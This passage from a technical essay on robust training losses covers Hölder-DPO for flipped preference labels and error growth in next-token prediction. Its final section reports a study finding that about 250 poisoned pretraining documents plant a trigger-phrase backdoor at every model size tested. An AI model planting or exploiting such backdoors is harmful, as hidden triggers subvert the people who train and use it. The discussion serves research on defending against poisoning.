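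The strength never exceeds 1, so a flipped pair has bounded influence if the gradient of log π is bounded, even though its loss is unbounded. But the influence doesn't fade as the pair becomes less plausible. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove this for DPO and for three variants meant to be more robust. For a fourth variant, IPO, the influence is unbounded.

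The proposed replacement, Hölder-DPO, is redescending. It applies the density power loss from regression, which multiplies each pair's push by q^β. With the default β = 2, the loss for one pair is approximately 2q³ − 3q², which lies between −1 and 0. The push is then 6q²(1 − q)², which is the same at q = 0.01 as at q = 0.99, so a flipped pair at q = 0.01 cancels one correct pair at q = 0.99 instead of 99 of them.

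DPO also avoids a problem that −p has in ordinary fine-tuning. Training usually starts at the reference model, where g is 0 and q is 1/2 for every pair, so no pair starts with a probability so low that a bounded loss gives it almost no gradient.

The proof that the influence vanishes requires the gradient of log π to be bounded and to change smoothly with the parameters. To estimate how many pairs are flipped, Fujisawa and colleagues also assume that the model can represent the true preferences exactly, that fewer than half the pairs are flipped, and that a well-trained model gives the flipped pairs almost no probability. The last assumption is reasonable when one response is clearly better, but it fails when the two are about equally good.

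In their first experiment, Fujisawa and colleagues had GPT2-large write film reviews, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They trained on 10,000 pairs, with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped, and Hölder-DPO had the highest average score at every flip rate. When 40% of the labels were flipped, the method estimated 24%, and 93% of the pairs it flagged had flipped labels. Raising β to 6 improved the estimate to 41%, but only 83% of the pairs it flagged had flipped labels.

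The method also did better on multilingual conversations with 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the preferred responses in the data set.

| Method | Win rate, Ministral-8B | Win rate, NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| R-DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied Hölder-DPO to Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without flipping any labels first. The method estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. That figure is uncertain because the earlier estimate depended heavily on β. Also, in many of the flagged pairs, both responses gave information in reply to a harmful request that a model should refuse, so flipping the label may not correct it.

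Removing the flagged pairs improved every method tested. Plain DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data, so the bounded loss may be more useful for finding bad labels than for the final training. But labels from an annotator with unusual values can look much like labels from a careless one, and automatic cleaning could remove both.

### Errors that build up over a sequence

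DPO scores whole responses, while supervised fine-tuning adds up losses for single tokens. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that adding up token losses can lead to large errors when the model is misspecified. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the model's distribution over whole sequences and the true one.

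If the model is correctly specified, the error guarantee for log-loss doesn't get worse as sequences get longer. If it is misspecified, the fitted model's error can be about H times that of the best available model, where H is the number of tokens in a sequence. For example, if the best model's error is 0.0001 and sequences have 1,000 tokens, the fitted model's error could be around 0.1. This can happen even when no model in the set assigns extremely low probabilities. If some models can assign probability zero, the ratio of the fitted model's error to the best model's has no limit.

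Bounding the comparison of whole sequences removes this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues apply the rho-estimator, a relative of the rho-posterior, to the probabilities of entire sequences. Apart from sampling error, its error is at most a constant multiple of the best model's. But like the rho-posterior, it has to search for competing models, which takes too much computation to be practical for large models.

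Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that fits one position at a time, whatever loss it uses, can have an error at least proportional to H times the best model's error, where H is the sequence length. The result concerns models with separate parameters for each position, and the best model's error in the proof is only 2^(−H). Language models share parameters across positions, so the result may not describe them well. It still rules out a general guarantee that switching from −log p to −p, or to any other token loss, stops errors from growing with length.

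Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant for one simple class of models that share parameters. With only two possible tokens, more computing time can reduce the factor, but the time needed rises steeply.

### Poisoned documents

The limits on bad data in earlier sections depend on clean data favouring the better hypothesis. But an attacker can choose bad examples that clean data don't contradict. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of backdoors, which are unwanted behaviours that appear only after a trigger phrase.

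Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in fine-tuning. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

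The counting argument for loss-based updates suggests an explanation, though the study didn't test it. A model with the backdoor and one without it can make the same predictions on clean text, because the trigger doesn't appear there. The average lead per clean point, Δ, is then zero, so adding clean text doesn't help the model without the backdoor. Only the prior favours that model, and k poisoned documents can overcome the prior once ηkB exceeds the logarithm of the prior odds, regardless of the amount of clean text.

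If this is right, a lower ceiling B would raise the number of documents an attacker needs, but that number still wouldn't grow with the amount of clean text. In real training, the amount of clean text may matter, because the same weights process both clean and poisoned text. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, a different backdoor slowly weakened.

A bounded token loss might work better against gibberish than this argument suggests, because random tokens have very low probabilities, where the gradient of −p is close to zero. It would probably protect less against harmful behaviour expressed in ordinary sentences, whose tokens are individually likely. It could also slow the model's learning of a true but surprising fact that appears in only a few documents, because, as with gibberish, the rest of the data don't support it.
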